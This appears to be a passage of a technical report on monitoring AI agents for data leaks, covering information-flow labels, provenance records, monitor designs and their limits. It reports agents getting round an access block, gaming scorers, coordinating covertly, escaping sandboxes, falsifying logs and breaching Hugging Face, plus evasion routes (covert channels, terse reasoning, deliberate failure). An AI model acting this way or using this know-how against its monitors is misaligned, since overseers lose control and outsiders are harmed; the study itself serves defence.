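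| NeuroTaint | Nothing; it estimates influence after the run | A complete log |

All of these methods depend on correct labels. If an employee marks a staff-only page as public, the monitor will let the agent send it to anyone. Labels also don't show whether content is true, so even with correct labels, the agent can send a customer the wrong delivery date.

The evidence is recent, and much of it has not been peer-reviewed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, lists CaMeL as peer-reviewed but Fides and NeuroTaint as unreviewed preprints. It advises readers to give less weight to conclusions about run-time enforcement and information-flow auditing than to those in better-established areas.

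### Labels inside the model

None of these designs can determine which parts of a model's context an output actually depends on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem and suggests three approaches. Researchers could replace all-or-nothing labels with a measure of how much information an output carries about each source. They could remove or alter an input and measure how the agent's actions change, which is close to what NeuroTaint has a model predict. Or they could study the model's internal workings closely enough to derive a simpler algorithm that stands in for the model, then track labels through that algorithm.

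The system in *GIF* (2026) labels each token (a word or part of a word) in the context and directly estimates how much information flows from the labelled tokens to those the model generates. Strong influence isn't always harmful, because the untrusted text may be the document the user asked about, and the private data may be necessary for the task. The system therefore gives the estimates to another language model, which allows or denies the action, rather than blocking every action whose estimate passes a threshold.

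Developers must also decide how finely to label the context. A single label for the whole context accumulates restrictions quickly, while token boundaries don't show where one source's information ends and another's begins. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests dividing the context along existing lines, such as by message or by the web address a text came from. The support agent could label each tool result separately, but a ticket that quotes an earlier staff reply would still mix two sources under one label.

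An estimate of influence can be useful without being fully reliable. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an existing method that identifies the inputs that appear to matter, then regenerates the output from those inputs alone. If the staff page seems irrelevant to a reply about a parcel, the system can remove the page and have the model write the reply again. The new reply doesn't need the page's label, provided that nothing else in the context came from the page. If the page was relevant after all, the reply may be worse, but it can't repeat the page's contents.

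### Declassification and its weak point

Some replies need restricted information. For example, if a refund requires approval, the reply has to tell the customer something about it. Declassification is a deliberate, authorised decision to release data that its label would otherwise block. Endorsement is the equivalent for integrity, a decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose.

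*Agent libOS* reports that researchers classify release policies by what information may go out, who may release it, where and when. For the refund rule, the support manager might allow emails to ticket authors to include the sentence "Your refund needs approval and may take five days" while the rule is in force, but keep the rest of the page restricted.

Only the data's owner, or somebody the owner appoints, should have the authority to release it. The agent shouldn't have that authority, because anyone who hijacked the agent would gain it too. The ticket can't grant it either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires that an authorised user, administrator or developer set the policy, and that outside content never widen the agent's permissions. A digital signature can help by proving who wrote a document, but the document may still be unsafe to follow.

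Endorsement, which means marking untrusted data as trusted, needs the same care. If A writes from a new address, the company could send a confirmation request to the address on file and trust the new one once A confirms. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small programming language for agents, limits endorsement in two ways. If untrusted data influenced the decision to endorse something, the result stays untrusted, so text in a ticket can't cause itself to be marked as trusted. Endorsing data also doesn't make it less confidential, so confirming A's address doesn't allow A to read the staff pages.

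An attacker who can't break the label rules will try to get a release approved. In FlowSeal, the labels determine which messages need a decision, and a checking model then has to distinguish leaks from legitimate messages. When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with a rule that approved everything, leakage under the joint-work requests rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. With a rule that blocked everything, leakage was 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks.

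*Agent libOS* takes a stricter approach. A classifier may block a release or refer it for further review, but it can't approve one. Each approval applies once, to one agent, one destination and one exact text. This prevents an agent from getting a harmless draft approved and then sending something else, though no approval can control what the recipient does with the message.

People can make these decisions, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation tire them and give attackers a chance to deceive them. If the support agent consulted a staff page in a fifth of its 10,000 daily sessions, staff would have to review 2,000 replies a day, which would take about 17 hours at thirty seconds each. The company can reduce this work by generating replies again without the page and by approving standard sentences in advance. A person would then review only the replies that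 still need information from the page in wording that hasn't been approved.

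## Judging whole sessions and groups of agents

Each step an agent takes can pass inspection even when the steps together leak information. Labels partly address this within one agent's context, but a leak can also build up over many sessions or pass from one agent to another. To find such a leak, a monitor has to compare steps that different tools recorded at different times.

### Harmless facts and repeated questions

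Suppose the support agent leaves three notes about a delivery problem. They omit the customer's name, but together they mention the customer's district, the order date and the product. If one in 500 of the company's million customers lives in that district, that leaves 2,000 people. If one in 100 of them ordered on that date, 20 remain. If one customer in 200 bought the product, there is about a 10% chance that anyone else matches all three facts. A check for personal data would pass each note, but a reader who has all three can probably identify the customer.

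Repeated questions can have a similar effect. Fides may let through a yes-or-no answer, which reveals little by itself, but each answer about whether a given refund needs approval can halve the range in which the approval limit might lie. Ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to find any whole-euro limit up to 1,000 euros. If the questions arrive in ten separate tickets, each session contains only one reply, which is harmless by itself.

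### A leak by way of the shared notes

On Monday, the support agent reads the staff-only refund page and leaves a note for its colleagues that refunds above 200 euros go to the duty manager. The company's data-flow map allows this because the notes are internal. On Tuesday, a second agent, whose job is to keep the public help pages up to date, reads the note and adds the rule to one of those pages. This agent has never opened the staff-only page.

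| Step | Session | Result of checking this step alone | What the record needs to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent reads the refund page | 81 | Permitted read | The page's identifier and label |
| Support agent writes note 407 | 81 | Permitted, since the note is internal | The note's identifier, session and inherited label |
| Help-page agent reads note 407 | 96 | Permitted read | The note's identifier and the reader's session |
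| Help-page agent publishes the rule | 96 | Permitted, since no source is marked confidential | The new page's identifier and session |

An investigator who starts from the published page can follow session 96 back to note 407, where the help-page agent's log ends. To find the leak, the investigator needs the record that the notes tool made on Monday, when the support agent wrote the note. That record contains session 81, which leads to the staff-only page.

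If the notes tool also stores the label and returns it with the text, the monitor can stop the leak before publication. As soon as the help-page agent reads the note, its context becomes staff-only, and the publishing tool rejects the text. A fingerprint check on the help page could miss the rule if the agents had reworded it.

### Joining the records

To reconstruct the relay, the company needs one identifier for each task, which the harness creates when the task starts and attaches to every model call, tool call and sub-agent. Without it, an investigator has to match records by time. At 10,000 support sessions a day, if each lasts two minutes, about 14 are running at any moment, all using the same tools.

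The records also have to identify the agent and the person or ticket it acts for. If all the agents share one database account, the database can't show which of them made a query. The records must include where the data came from and the messages agents send each other. Those messages include anything one agent writes where another will read it, even if nobody intended that place for communication.

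Wang and colleagues call the joined record execution provenance and represent it as a graph. Some nodes are pieces of information, such as documents, tool results and messages, and others are steps, such as a tool call or the start of a sub-agent. Each link has a type, which shows whether a document supports a statement or merely influenced it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

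A program can search such a graph for a path from a staff-only page to a public one that doesn't pass through an approved release. It would find the path through note 407. But a path shows only that information could have travelled that way. If a note covers ten subjects, the graph connects every agent that reads the note to all ten sources, so restrictions accumulate, which is the same problem that makes labels hard to use.

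The graph is also only as reliable as the records it is built from. Wang and colleagues found that few systems reported protecting their traces against later changes, and that no benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain from source to outcome.

### Limits on what a session may do

Answering a question about one parcel requires only one customer's record. The monitor can count how many customers' records a session has read and hold the next query when the count exceeds what the task needs. It should count customers rather than queries, because a single query may return thousands of customers' records. The limit has to be based on the type of ticket, since a hijacked agent could claim to need more.

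Some legitimate tickets involve several customers, so the company can choose a limit based on its past sessions. If 0.5% of harmless sessions read more than two customers' records, a limit of two would interrupt 50 of them a day.

Such a limit restricts bulk collection but doesn't prevent slow collection. With a limit of two records per session, 10,000 sessions a day could still read 20,000 records. The monitor therefore also needs counts over longer periods for each ticket author, recipient and confidential page. A count of replies that drew on the refund page could reveal the ten questions, even if they came from ten addresses. Sub-agents have to share the count of the task that started them, or an agent could get a new allowance by starting a sub-agent.

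Counts don't help with the email that sends B's record to A. The agent needs to read only one record to make that mistake.

### Learning an agent's normal behaviour: Agent-Sentry

Somebody has to decide what each type of task requires before a monitor can enforce a limit. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, try to learn this from an agent's earlier runs. Their system concentrates on prompt injection and checks each action that changes something or sends data, using the steps that led up to it:

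1. For every value in a tool call, the agent reports which earlier step supplied it and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry builds a provenance graph from these reports.
2. A classifier estimates the probability that the action is malicious. It uses 17 features of the graph, such as the order of the tools and the share of values that came from untrusted sources. Agent-Sentry allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above.
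3. If the probability lies in between, the system looks up recipients, account numbers and similar values in a list from earlier harmless runs. It allows the action if it finds them there and they came from a trusted source this time.
4. A language model judges the remaining cases. It compares the action with the user's request and looks at short excerpts of any untrusted text that supplied a value.

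The classifier learns from recorded runs with and without successful attacks. In attacked runs, Sequeira and Iqbal labelled only the attacker's action as malicious, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to reject the user's legitimate actions.

In one Agent-Sentry example, the same email address is a proper recipient in some tasks and the place an attacker wants email sent in others. A list of approved addresses has to allow both uses or neither. Agent-Sentry detects that the address came from untrusted text, and the judge then blocks the email because the user hadn't asked for one.

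Sequeira and Iqbal also tested a version that replaces the classifier with rules. They wrote eleven simple checks, and a program searched for combinations of results that occurred only in harmless actions or only in attacks. This version allows any action that matches none of the resulting rules, so a new kind of attack could pass because it resembles nothing in the earlier runs.

For the tests, the researchers built Agent-Sentry Bench, a set of 5,380 recorded runs by seven agents, 2,081 of which contain a successful attack. They also used runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a suite with coding, shopping and daily-life tasks. The table gives averages across the seven agents.

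| Runs used for fitting | Runs used for testing | Version | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry Bench | Other runs from the same set | Classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Agent-Sentry Bench | Other runs from the same set | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Agent-Sentry Bench | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Classifier | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Agent-Sentry Bench | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |
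| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Other runs from the same suites | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's headline result, in the last row, comes from testing the rules on the same runs used to create them. The researchers did this to compare Agent-Sentry with CaMeL and another system, Progent, whose policies also draw on knowledge of the whole test. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of harmless runs, while Progent blocked 88.4% and allowed 93.7%. The other rows are a better guide to how Agent-Sentry would treat sessions it hasn't seen.

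The classifier did much worse on the two outside suites, partly because a typical request there tells the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it. The account number then comes from untrusted text even when nobody is attacking. Support tickets are similar, since the customer's question and order number both come from a stranger's text. If the support agent's sessions differed from the training data as much as those suites did, the classifier would block about 3,560 of 10,000 harmless sessions a day. Training on the company's own sessions would probably help, but even with a 3.6% error rate, the classifier would block 360.

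On Agent-Sentry Bench, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as good as the whole system. The earlier stages mainly save time and reduce the system's dependence on one prompt. They left 3.1% of actions for the judge, which cut the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 seconds. With an untuned prompt, the judge alone allowed 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

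Agent-Sentry depended less on the wording of an attack than many of the detectors Liu tested. It blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of attacks across three ways of phrasing the planted text. But all the attacks came from recordings, so no attacker could react to the defence. Sequeira and Iqbal also acknowledge that the agent's reports about its own sources may be wrong or influenced by an attacker. Agent-Sentry compares the reports with the source texts, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

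The system would probably miss the leak through the shared notes. Its graph covers one agent's work on one request, and a company may well classify its own notes as a trusted source.

### Agents that belong to other organisations

The company can join the records of the support agent and the help-page agent because it runs both. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the interacting agents have: singular governance, where one organisation controls every agent; federated governance, where several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules; and open environments, where no central authority exists. With each successive tier, more of the controls depend on somebody outside the company.

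Under singular governance, the company can require the same task identifier everywhere, read every message and shut down any agent. If it then connects the support agent to a courier firm's agent through a shared logistics platform, it can still inspect what its own agent sends and receives. But it can't see what the courier's agent does with a customer's address afterwards. The two firms would have to agree on common identifiers, how long to keep records, and when one must report an incident to the other.

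A customer might also have a personal assistant agent write the tickets. The support agent then deals with an unknown program in an open environment, and the company can control only its own side. One setting Reid and colleagues consider for this tier tightly restricts what the organisation's agent may do. Here, the company could treat the assistant like any other outsider and limit each of the support agent's sessions to the ticket author's record.

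Their framework identifies who can act on a risk, which helps a company find where its own monitoring ends. They describe it as an analytical selection of risks and controls, weighted by current evidence, and it doesn't measure how much leakage any control would prevent. Some of the failures they list, such as agents coordinating through hidden messages or acting faster than people can intervene, would also defeat monitoring inside one company.

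### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. The model receives the whole conversation, including tool calls, their results and the agent's written reasoning. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules, classifies each case by category and severity, and sends suspicious ones to people.

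One of the cases shows why the monitor needs to see the whole session. An agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It built a piece of code in small steps, none of which looked clearly wrong, before it gave up and respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour and changed them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but didn't stop.

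According to Tarre, the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, many because OpenAI's staff were testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues its own goal.

These figures count what the monitor found, so they don't measure how much it missed. If 500 of the alerts concerned real misbehaviour, the monitor would have missed about 56 other cases if it catches 90% of them, but 4,500 if it catches only 10%. Similarly, the absence of top-severity alerts could mean that there were no serious incidents or that the monitor didn't recognise them. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the rate of missed cases in real traffic.

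The monitor flagged every session that employees had reported on their own. This is some evidence that it works, but employees tend to report behaviour they can see, and those cases are probably also easy for a monitor to catch. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in unusual or local setups. That could still be up to 10,000 sessions in every ten million, and unusual setups may not be as safe as standard ones.

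A review after the session also comes too late to prevent a leak. The support agent would have sent its email by then, so the company could only investigate, inform the customer and fix the cause. OpenAI hopes a faster version could eventually check actions before they happen.

### The Hugging Face incident as a monitoring case

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes that were supposed to keep the agents apart. But the agents could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they began to leave messages for each other there. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief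 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. They divided the work, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but gave the others useful information. A reviewer who read only one session would have seen just part of the plan, and perhaps an action that made no sense for that agent's own task.

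OpenAI had several opportunities to notice. The table follows its technical report of August 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use an earlier message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board's existence or significance |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious network activity, which responders traced to the evaluation and its message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
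| 5 July | An outage of the package service led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator rights over it | OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew credentials and restricted requests; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool reported unusual identity-related activity | Responders began to stop the evaluations and investigate |
| 20 July | Credentials from the agents' files matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation altogether |

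Agents set up the new message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) singles out the alert of 27 June, when responders already knew agents were using an improvised message board. OpenAI explains that nobody understood at the time what the board and the unintended internet access meant for containment.

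The alerts in June and July came from network activity, an outage and identity-related calls, not from software that read the agents' messages to each other. The company also failed to combine what its people knew. A team had seen the message board in May and responders had traced activity to it in June, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not recognize its significance.

Simple counts of entries in the package service might have revealed the problem. By 20 July, the part of its storage that held the main board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million belonged to messages and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use of the service. A limit on how many entries an agent should create when installing software would probably have raised an alarm. But many agents shared a credential, which made their requests harder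 to tell apart. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the July outage.

The investigators had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. The transcripts didn't show when individual actions happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times and check their method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI could supply. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Resets had erased parts of many sessions, and some communication had taken place elsewhere.

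Some records were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the log show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments, but they can't rule out subtler ones. These false records seem to conflict with OpenAI's report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, though the two reports may describe different logs. In either case, a company should record each tool call with a program outside the agent's reach rather than rely on a log that the agent's own machine produces.

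Reading the transcripts was itself a problem. The researchers spent six days on site and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to have copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them. That model had also taken part in the incident. The copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One, for instance, did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive in giving a malicious code change a harmless description. The researchers found no specific case of the copies lying but doubt they would have detected any.

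OpenAI later ran its auto-review system, which has a model check risky tool calls before they run, on recordings from the incident. The agents had run without this system during the evaluation. In preliminary tests, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so this result rests on the company's own account. The result also concerns actions that OpenAI already knew were dangerous. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

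## What content monitoring cannot detect

A monitor can work as designed, with staff who act on every alert, and still miss a leak. The data may leave by a route the monitor doesn't cover or in a form it doesn't recognise. The agent may convey the data through its choices or timing instead of words. If the monitor is a language model, the text it reads may mislead it.

### Four classes of evasion

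Permitted tools often open routes that nobody is monitoring. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had restricted its agents' direct connections to the internet, but the package service could make outside requests on their behalf. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for approval before running many of the commands that could contact unknown servers, but one command it ran without asking also looked up an internet address, and the lookup carried secrets out. A monitor that reads only the support agent's emails would miss leaks like these.

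Changing the form of a text, for example by paraphrasing, translating or encrypting it, defeats methods that depend on wording. Labels still work after such a change, but they also block harmless replies.

An agent can also convey information without writing it down, as with the refunds of 190 and 210 euros, so every message in a leak may be accurate and harmless. Another agent could learn from the order of the support agent's notes, or from how long a reply takes. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines timing channels as those that transmit information by when something happens rather than what happens.

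If the monitor is a language model, an attacker can plant text aimed at it, or the agent can give it a plausible but false account of an action. Adding a guard model doesn't necessarily add an independent barrier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers optimised one attack against the model and another against its guard, and the combination got past both.

### The confinement problem

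Computer scientists studied these leaks long before language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing that data to its owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong output as evidence. A leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson sorted the possible routes into three kinds:

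- Storage channels are places where one program can write and another can read, such as files.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program needs for its job, such as the bill, which its owner also receives.
- Covert channels are things that nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer.

The support agent's shared notes are a storage channel, its emails are a legitimate channel, and the delay before it replies is a covert channel.

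The simplest rule that would prevent leaks is total isolation, where the program calls no other program and stores nothing between uses. Lampson considered this impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. A looser rule lets the program call others if each is trusted or confined in the same way. The leak through the shared notes broke this rule because the help-page agent could read what the support agent wrote and was free to publish it.

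Lampson proposed that the customer determine what goes into legitimate and covert channels. If the customer can calculate the bill from a published price list, the program cannot encode anything in the bill. The operating system would have to enforce the same principle for covert channels, for instance by slowing the program to a fixed pace.

Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 paper in which Steven Lipner concluded that closing the storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead, but closing the covert channel seems to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much each channel can carry. He estimated that a suitably restricted bill would leak only a few bits or tens of bits.

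He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. The same doubt applies to a company's map of its agent's data flows. The company can add flows as it discovers them, but it can't prove that none are missing.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the absence of a leak without reference to the form that a leak might take. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let w be any sequence of commands given to the system, and let w∖G be the same sequence without the commands of group G. Then G doesn't interfere with user u if, for every possible w:

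output to u after w = output to u after w∖G

For the support agent, G could be the staff who edit the refund page, and u could be customer A. Noninterference would require A to receive the same replies whatever the staff had written. The agent could not quote the page, paraphrase it or make choices that reveal its contents. It also could not do its job, because its reply to a request for a 210-euro refund has to depend on the refund limit on the page. The company therefore needs exceptions, which declassification is meant to provide.

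The definition applies to a mathematical model of the system. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the model's outputs include all the information the system gives its users, so a proof covers timing only if the outputs include it. They exclude information that users get elsewhere and conclusions that users draw by combining facts they are allowed to have. The three harmless notes that together identify a customer could therefore pass. Their model is also deterministic, but a language model may answer the same ticket differently each time, so a test would have to compare the probabilities of different replies.

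SRI, the research institute where the two worked, says noninterference provided a formal basis for military security policies and for ways of verifying systems that implement them. A monitor that watches an agent work can't verify noninterference, because the definition compares two histories and the monitor sees only the one that happened. The company can approximate the comparison by running the same ticket repeatedly with two versions of the refund page. A consistent difference in the replies would reveal an influence, but matching replies wouldn't rule one out, because it might appear with a different ticket.

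### Why no filter can be perfect

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, studied filters that judge a model's output by its meaning. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes. They also treat a transformed version of a forbidden text as forbidden if the recipient can reverse the change. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the filter permits some texts and forbids others.
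2. For any permitted text, there is a reversible transformation that produces it from a forbidden one.
3. The filter doesn't know which transformations the recipient can reverse, so any permitted text may be a forbidden one in disguise.
4. A filter that never lets a forbidden text through must therefore block everything.

This result means a filter can't be certain about any single message, but it doesn't show how many real leaks a filter would miss. When the support agent emails B's address to A by mistake, it hasn't disguised the address. Real models also make mistakes when they attempt complicated transformations. Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result doesn't cover filters that examine the model's inputs as well as its outputs, and that they didn't consider methods that examine the model's internal workings.

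A second limit comes from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore can't reliably judge every program that an agent might write. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. A company can also still block every program that its checker can't verify, though this will block some harmless ones.

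Even a filter that judged each message perfectly could let through permitted messages that someone later combines into forbidden content. Glukhov and colleagues show that, in the worst case, two permitted outputs are enough, because a user who can keep asking can extract any text one bit at a time using them. Only a system with a single possible output would prevent this completely. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with measures such as access control, rather than waiting for better filters.

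*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to reach a related conclusion. Its main theorem concerns a filter that screens prompts and runs much faster than the model it protects. The theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. If a prompt hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, the model has time to open it but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

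The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied, and that the filter can't look inside the model. It establishes only that some model exists for which every such filter fails. Ball and colleagues construct that model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. Another theorem shows that a filter on outputs can fail even when it has more computing power than the model. It also relies on a specially constructed model, and on a measure of harm that the filter can't consult.

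Ball and colleagues prove that no filter outside a model is guaranteed to work for every model. This is narrower than their conclusion that outside filters can't make a model safe. Their theorems don't show how often filters fail on the models companies use. They also don't apply to rules that can be enforced without judging text. For example, if the email tool can send only to the ticket author's address on file, even a well-disguised instruction can't make it send anywhere else.

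### How much an output can carry

A company that can't recognise every disguised message can still limit how much information any message could contain. An output with N possible values conveys at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is enough to distinguish two possibilities. Each further output multiplies the number of possible combinations, so the bits add up. The table applies this limit to the support agent's 10,000 replies a day, assuming that a free-text reply has 1,000 characters from a set of 64.

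| Form of the reply | Most bits per reply | Most per day | Replies needed to convey one card number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) | 50 |
| One of eight options | 3 | 30,000 bits (3.75 kilobytes) | 17 |
| Free text | 6,000 | 60 million bits (7.5 megabytes) | 1 |

A 16-digit card number takes about 50 bits to encode, since the last digit can be calculated from the other fifteen. A single free-text email could in theory hold 120 card numbers. These figures are upper limits, and an email that reads like ordinary English can hide much less. The daily totals also assume that one party can collect every reply. If each customer could send three tickets a day and each reply was one of eight options, sending a card number to one customer would take six days. An attacker with several accounts would need less time.

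Short secrets get much less protection. Revealing the refund limit would take ten yes-or-no answers, and each eight-option reply can carry as much information as three of those, so four replies could reveal it. A single yes or no can reveal whether somebody is a customer.

For routine questions, the support agent could choose one of eight standard replies instead of writing free text, and a trusted program could insert the delivery date and other details from the ticket author's record. The customer would receive a specific answer, but the agent would control only three bits of it. Unusual questions would still need a person or a free-text reply, and the company would have to make sure that none of the eight replies itself disclosed confidential information.

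The calculation has to include everything the agent can vary. If the agent can also choose not to reply, a yes-or-no question has three possible outcomes and conveys up to 1.6 bits. If it can choose which second of a given minute to reply in, the timing alone conveys up to 5.9 bits, nearly twice as much as the list of eight options.

Timing and the choice to send therefore need their own limits. The program around the agent can send exactly one reply to each ticket, at a fixed interval after the ticket arrives. If the agent hasn't chosen by then, the program can send one of the eight standard replies, so that lateness doesn't create a ninth outcome. Every customer would then have to wait as long as the slowest acceptable reply takes. The number, order and recipients of other tool calls need similar rules.

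### Three adversaries

How much these limits matter depends on what the company is defending against. An outsider who plants text in a ticket doesn't have the data and needs the agent to send it. An agent that makes a mistake or oversteps has the data but doesn't try to hide what it does. An agent that does try to hide its actions has the data, knows what ordinary work looks like, and may know that software is monitoring it.

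| Adversary | Methods that still help | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can plant text | Plans fixed in advance, integrity labels, recipient checks and limits per customer; detectors stop some attempts | Repeated attempts in new wording; text aimed at a judge |
| Agent that errs or oversteps openly | Exact matching, recipient checks, judges, written reasoning and review of whole sessions | Accidental paraphrase; mistakes that look correct |
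| Agent that conceals | Withholding data, confidentiality labels, fixed recipients, short lists of outputs and fixed timing | Free text to a permitted reader; choices within permitted actions; deliberately poor work |

The impossibility results matter least for an agent that makes mistakes, because they depend on somebody disguising a message. An agent that conceals what it is doing comes closest to the case they describe, but it also needs a recipient who can interpret what it sends. The recipient could be an outsider or another agent that reads the shared notes.

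An outsider may plant text that tells the agent to hide what it is doing. The company then faces the outsider's purpose combined with the agent's skill. It therefore needs to know how well its model can hide its actions when instructed to, even if the model never does so otherwise.

### What OpenAI found about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could evade monitors of its written reasoning "under adversarial conditions". OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

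OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors that see only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Monitors that saw only the reasoning, and those that saw both, generally did worse on Astra than on Sol even when nobody encouraged evasion, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and sometimes almost none. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, but the reasons were not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skilfully.

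Astra also has more control than Sol over what its reasoning reveals. When OpenAI gave the models rules about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed them in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length. In March 2026, OpenAI considered this ability unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, and it didn't test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

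It is still unclear why Astra has greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that a new design leaves part of that reasoning outside natural language, which makes it harder for people to follow. Several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, objected that The Information's original report of the design had caused undue alarm. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design doesn't explain the greater control.

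The next table summarises tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave. In the last two, it also told Astra to avoid detection.

| Task given to Astra | Monitor that saw only reasoning | Monitor that saw reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy server | Caught every attack, but fewer once Astra knew about the monitor | Caught every attack |
| Escape a sandbox and disable a test monitor | Missed some, mostly when Astra reasoned little | Caught every escape |
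| Answer dangerous-knowledge questions wrongly | Caught under 11% | Caught close to none |
| Fail coding tasks on purpose | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

### How far the case for monitoring goes

Defenders of monitoring can reply that it still catches failures nobody hides and makes hiding harder. The first two rows support this, since attacking a server is hard to mistake for ordinary work. In another test, Astra had to secretly solve difficult maths problems while writing software. A monitor that saw everything and was looking for unrelated maths caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside ordinary text, so a harmful plan that needs such reasoning would be hard to conceal.

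The reply is much weaker when the harmful act looks like ordinary work. A deliberate wrong answer can be identical to an honest mistake, which is why the monitors caught so few in the last two rows. Monitors would have similar trouble if the support agent chose which refunds to delay or gave one customer a poor answer. Such choices also need little reasoning, so the result on maths problems is little evidence that monitors would catch them.

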